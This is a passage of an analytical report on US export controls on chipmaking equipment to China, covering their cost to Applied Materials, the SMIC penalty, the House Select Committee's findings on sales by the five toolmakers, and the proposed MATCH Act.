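Applied did estimate the cost of later controls. On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese chipmakers, toolmakers and related companies. It also controlled 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, restricted the stacked memory used in AI processors, and extended US jurisdiction over some foreign-made machines. In February 2025, Applied estimated that recent export restrictions would cost it about $400 million in fiscal 2025, about half of it in the quarter to April. Its China sales that quarter fell by about $450 million from the previous quarter, so the estimate would explain less than half of the drop.

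BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. Until then, Entity List restrictions had applied to the named company but not automatically to its subsidiaries, so Applied might still supply a fab that a listed chipmaker owned through a separate company, if no other control applied. TrendForce's *Latest U.S. Export Curbs on Chinese Blacklisted Subsidiaries Could Cost Applied Materials* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one. Exporters also had to look more closely at customers in which a listed company held a large minority stake.

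TipRanks, drawing on the company's regulatory filing, reported that Applied expected to lose about $110 million in revenue that quarter and $600 million in fiscal 2026. BIS issued the rule with only four weeks left in the quarter, and losing $110 million every four weeks would come to about $1.4 billion a year, more than twice the fiscal 2026 estimate. Applied may have expected to get licences or find other buyers later, but not in time for the machines due to ship in October. Despite the expected loss, Applied Materials (2025) reported revenue of $6.80 billion for the quarter, $100 million more than the midpoint of its August forecast.

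The $600 million estimate was never properly tested, because BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025 after a trade truce between Washington and Beijing. Applied's fiscal 2026 had begun on 27 October, so the rule applied for only the first two weeks of the year, and the year's record revenue is not evidence that the estimate was too high. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule is back in force unless BIS extended the suspension.

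Applied's estimates of lost revenue equal just under 10% of the previous year's revenue for the October 2022 rule, about 1.5% for the restrictions of winter 2024–25 and about 2% for the Affiliates Rule. Applied gave no figure for the October 2023 rule. Most of the cost of the 2022 rule came from fabs that Applied could no longer supply, and the Affiliates Rule added no machines to the control list. The December 2024 rule added machines and named customers, while the October 2023 rule mainly added machines. Because Applied's range is so broad, losing a customer means losing sales of every kind of machine, along with parts and service. Adding specialised machines to the list costs Applied much less if it is already barred from selling to the customers who want them.

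### The SMIC settlement

The first question on the November 2023 call came from Rasgon, who asked about an investigation, just reported by Reuters, into Applied's shipments to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Hill said only that Applied had a year earlier disclosed a subpoena about certain China shipments and was cooperating. The case ended in February 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), Applied had sent ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2020, without applying for a licence. BIS valued the goods at about $126 million and set the penalty at twice that, the legal maximum. It dated the violations to 2021 and 2022. In its own statement, Applied Materials (2026) put the penalty at $252.5 million, dated the shipments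 from November 2020 to July 2022, and attributed them to a "misunderstanding" of whether the regulations applied. It added that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action. All the shipments predated even the October 2022 rule, so the case does not show whether Applied complied with the October 2023 rule.

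## How observers judged the update as sales to China continued

SEMI (2023), a trade association with more than 3,000 member companies across the electronics supply chain, responded on the day BIS released the October 2023 rules. It acknowledged the government's security aims but warned of "the risks of unilateral and broad controls". It promised to study the rules' effects and did not ask for specific changes.

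The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) set out detailed objections in its January 2024 comment on the equipment rule. It accepted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed on a common list of machines, which supports Applied's description of the update as mainly alignment. But it objected to the end-use controls, which it called "completely unilateral". Japanese and Dutch officials have legal powers to stop some sales of unlisted items, but neither government had imposed an equivalent ban.

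BIS promised to presume approval where a foreign machine did the same job, but the association doubted this would help, because an American seller would still have to apply while its foreign rival would not, and some companies had waited years for an answer. It also wrote of having to prepare "thousands" of applications, far more than the 25 extra a year that BIS had estimated in 2022 for the end-use control on chipmaking. The association gave no breakdown of its figure, so it may be exaggerated.

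The association also suggested that BIS no longer needed the end-use controls, since it had now listed the most advanced machines. Dropping those controls would have let Applied sell its ordinary etchers and implanters to unlisted advanced fabs again. Later critics, by contrast, thought BIS had left too many ordinary machines uncontrolled.

### Five toolmakers' sales

The fullest account of those sales came from the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), a bipartisan committee that studies competition with the party. It published *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025, after an 11-month investigation. Applied, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which together have an estimated 80–85% of the world market, gave the committee sales data for fiscal 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025.

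The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. Its press release, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), put China's share of revenue at 36% each for Applied and ASML, 41% for KLA, 42% for Lam and 44% for Tokyo Electron. Applied's own figure for fiscal 2024 was 37%. The committee counted sales to chip factories, and Applied also sells display equipment in China, which may explain the difference.

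The committee took the companies' figures as accurate, and the companies' fiscal years differ. Its term "restricted entities" covers companies on any of three US lists, along with their known affiliates. The lists are the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List imposes export licence requirements, so Applied could lawfully sell to some "restricted" buyers without a licence.

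The House Select Committee on the CCP did not allege that any of the five companies had broken US, Dutch or Japanese law. Each company told the committee that its operations complied with export controls or that it had adequate procedures for complying.

The committee also did not judge the October 2023 rule separately. It grouped the listed machines into one set of more than three dozen "chokepoint" tools, which BIS controls for all of China. It concluded that the controls had impeded advanced production "with some success" but had "significant gaps".

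Revenue shows how much Chinese companies bought and, where the seller identifies its customers, who bought it, but not which chips the machines made or how many of those chips worked. Applied's accounts would record the sale of an etcher the same way whether it stayed on a line for 28-nanometre car chips or later moved to a 7-nanometre line. Even a very effective control on advanced fabs could coincide with record sales if other fabs were expanding fast enough.

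### Few advanced chips

BIS set out to restrict advanced-node chips, not to shrink China's chip industry. The continued sales are not a failure by that standard, and some of the best evidence for this view comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP itself. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and imposed countrywide equipment controls in 2022. Chinese companies had a low single-digit percentage of the world market for such chips, while their share of the market for older chips was rising.

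The committee also collected estimates of how many Ascend AI processors Huawei, China's largest chip designer, would make in 2025. The US government estimated no more than 200,000. One outside analysis put the figure at 800,000, falling to about 300,000 in 2026. The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, so even the high estimate for Huawei is under 6% of the American number. The gap in total performance is larger, because many of the American chips were Nvidia Blackwells, which have two to four times the performance of Huawei's best chip.

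The October 2023 rule's contribution is much harder to judge. According to the outside analysis, the fall in 2026 would come because Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, not because it lacked machines for making the processor. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet scanners to China, and the October 2022 rule had already cut off American equipment for advanced fabs. SMIC was nevertheless making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by 2023. The low output is therefore reasonable evidence that the restrictions as a whole had an effect, but weak evidence that BIS's October 2023 additions did.

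BIS also approved much of this trade. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its listed affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and returned or had yet to decide the rest. It approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications. The committee thought these approvals were very unlikely to be for advanced equipment. The government had thus often decided to allow sales of older-generation machines, even to a company on the Entity List.

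### Machines that serve both kinds of fab

Observers who say the controls failed argue mainly that most chipmaking machines are "node-agnostic", meaning a fab can use them for both old and new processes. A mature-node fab can buy them without a licence, then pass them on or start making more advanced chips than the seller or BIS expected.

The October 2023 rule controlled ASML's less precise immersion scanners only when they were bound for advanced logic production. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for one such model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Orders for two higher-precision models fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted them. In 2024, 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold went to China, up from 26% in 2022.

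A fab can use the NXT:1980i to make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently than with a newer machine. 28-nanometre fabs also commonly use it. The committee suspected that some buyers were stockpiling the scanners or diverting them to advanced lines. The order figures show that Chinese fabs switched to the best machine they could still get, but not where any scanner ended up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* attributes such buying partly to allied governments' delays in following US controls, which can last months and give China time to stockpile equipment.

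Applied sells no scanners, but its DRAM sales raise a similar problem. The committee described ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) as the major exception among China's advanced chipmakers because it was not on the Entity List. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT, and all five, including Applied, sold to a sister company in Beijing. CXMT probably also bought the older-generation DRAM equipment that lifted Applied's China sales in late 2023. It now plans to expand into high-bandwidth memory. There is no evidence that it will use Applied's 2023 machines for this, but making older memory can still give the company experience and revenue.

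One weakness of listing companies by name is that BIS often acts after they have bought what they need. A subsidiary of Shenzhen's state investment agency owns the chipmakers PXW, SwaySure and PST. BIS listed PXW in December 2022 but the other two only in December 2024. SwaySure and PST were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers during those two years or shortly before. The committee added that Chinese companies can work together without owning one another, so even the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had issued eight days earlier, would miss some of them.

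Lam's sales show the same pattern. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that were later restricted, by February 2025, rose by $2 billion. The committee suggested that Lam may have moved business from the first group to newer companies doing the same work. This comparison calls for some caution because the committee drew up the second group with hindsight. BIS tends to list companies that are building up capacity, and such companies will have bought a lot of equipment before they were listed.

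Customers already on one of the three lists when they bought from Applied supplied about 2% of its worldwide revenue over the period, compared with nearly 4% at Lam and 1% at KLA. Almost all of Applied's Chinese revenue therefore came from buyers that were on none of the lists at the time of sale. This fits both the view that Applied followed the rules and the critics' view that the lists were too short.

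### Sales that went to foreign companies

The industry complained that American companies would lose business to foreign ones, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found some support for this. Applied, Lam and KLA together sold $786 million of equipment in 2024 to companies that were restricted at the time, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two foreign companies' combined sales to them had more than tripled. A general boom in China can't explain all of that increase, because these customers' share of the two companies' Chinese revenue also grew by half.

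However, Applied could not have made most of the foreign sales, since ASML mainly sells scanners, which Applied does not make. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is the more relevant figure. The 56% fall implies that the three American companies' annual sales to restricted customers dropped by about $1 billion. Over the same two years, their sales to China as a whole rose, with Applied's up by nearly $3 billion.

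Chinese toolmakers are the other possible winners. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited an analysis in which local companies won 47% of the equipment tenders that Chinese contract chipmakers held from January to August 2023. The committee, drawing on 2024 studies by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave a much lower figure. It put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, and their share of the world market at 3.2%, up from 1.3%. A count of tenders may give a cheap cleaning machine the same weight as an expensive etcher, so the 14% is probably the better measure of how much business foreign companies had lost.

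Either way, the growth came before the October 2023 rule could have had much effect. China had also set targets for making its own equipment as early as 2015. The association argued that limits on servicing were forcing even mature-node fabs to replace American machines with Chinese ones, although Applied could still service machines at those fabs. The argument makes more sense if the fabs were worried about further controls, or if suppliers could not determine what a fab made.

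### Proposals for countrywide controls

The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted BIS to rely less on what a particular buyer makes. It proposed requiring a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send any machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers anywhere in China. Fabs making chips at around 90 nanometres and below widely use these wafers. Toolmakers can sometimes redesign a machine to fall just outside a narrow technical limit, but they could hardly design around wafer size. Such a control would cover much of the mature-node equipment that Applied still sells in China.

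The industry and the committee disagreed about how broader controls would affect China's own toolmakers. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that controlling only the newest machines leaves Chinese toolmakers a small market and little reason to invest, while extending the controls to ordinary machines would give them a huge market. The committee thought narrow controls helped Chinese toolmakers more, because they could replace foreign machines one at a time while learning from fabs that otherwise ran on foreign equipment. Under a broad ban, they would have to replace everything at once, with fewer working fabs to sell to. The committee also thought the toolmakers might already have as much state money as they could usefully spend.

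The effectiveness of a broad ban probably depends on the type of machine. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced production needs, though they may be slower and too few, while Chinese lithography remains far behind. If that is right, a broad ban would be least effective in Applied's main product lines, where China is closest to replacing the tools it lost.

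BIS has not taken up the committee's proposal. ChinaTalk notes that the equipment controls have had no substantive update since December 2024 and that the Trump administration has been reluctant to add to them. In April 2026, however, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Pete Ricketts, the Republican who leads the Senate version, called the existing controls "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) and said Beijing used front companies to get around them.

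The bill is much narrower than the committee's 300-millimetre proposal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, it would ban sales of immersion scanners to the whole of China and restrict certain Chinese companies. An amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. The bill would also write existing US controls into law, so no president could drop them alone. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, Washington would apply its own rules to their machines on the grounds that the machines contain or depend on American technology.

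Much of this would keep Applied under restrictions it already faces and place similar ones on its foreign competitors. The cost to Applied would depend partly on which machines officials counted as chokepoints. The April text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) and a June amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would both make a longer list more likely. Officials who left off a machine named in the bill would have to certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged on the list.

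The bill's biggest change for Tokyo Electron and ASML could be to servicing, since their engineers still maintain machines in advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect those machines to stop working within a year without this support, but it is sceptical because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same job for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers, especially for scanners. Negotiators have since softened this part of the bill. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that foreign companies would need US permission to service restricted tools, instead of facing an outright ban. How much that would level the competition would depend on how readily BIS gave permission.

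In July 2026, when US lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Dutch government said in November that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

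On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the three measures to the defence bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act has a much better chance of passing than it would have alone. The act was not yet law on 5 December, when the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress aimed to hold the final vote before its year-end recess.
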